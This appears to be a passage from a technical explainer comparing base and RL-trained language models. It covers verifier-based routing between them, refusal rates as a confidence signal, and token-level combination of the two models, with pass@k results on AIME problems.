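With a verifier, a user can try the trained model first and send only the prompts it fails on to the base model. In an invented example, training raises the chance that a sample is correct from 0.2 to 0.8 on 97% of prompts, but lowers it from 0.05 to zero on the other 3%. The table compares three ways to use up to 62 samples per prompt, each of which stops at the first correct answer.

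| Policy | Prompts solved | Average samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 99.9% | 5.4 |
| Trained model only | 97.0% | 3.1 |
| Two samples from the trained model, then up to 60 from the base model | 99.9% | 2.0 |

The mixed policy uses fewer samples than the trained model alone because it doesn't waste 62 attempts on prompts the trained model can no longer solve. However, the provider has to keep both models available.

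Without a verifier, a user could draw a few samples from the trained model and pay for more only when the answers differ. This saves money on easy prompts but can miss mistakes that the model makes consistently, such as the wrong answers that ProRL kept repeating on its locked problems.

Refusals may also be a poor signal. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy was about the same on the questions that all the models in this comparison attempted. DeepSeek-R1's confidence matched its accuracy better than DeepSeek-V3's. A confidence threshold may therefore work for some models, but developers need to test it on their own prompts.

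The base model and the trained model can also write one answer together. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model writes the answer and the trained model replaces about 4% of its tokens. The paper tests two pairs of models on 120 AIME problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| First pair: trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
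| First pair: combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Second pair: base model | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Second pair: trained model | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Second pair: combined | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

In both pairs, the combination kept most of the gain in pass@1 and had the highest pass@256. Both models must process the text, which roughly doubles the computation per token. At pass@1, the trained model alone is slightly better and uses about half the computation per token. The combination better suits a user with a verifier and a large sampling budget, though a fair test would give the trained model alone about twice as many samples.
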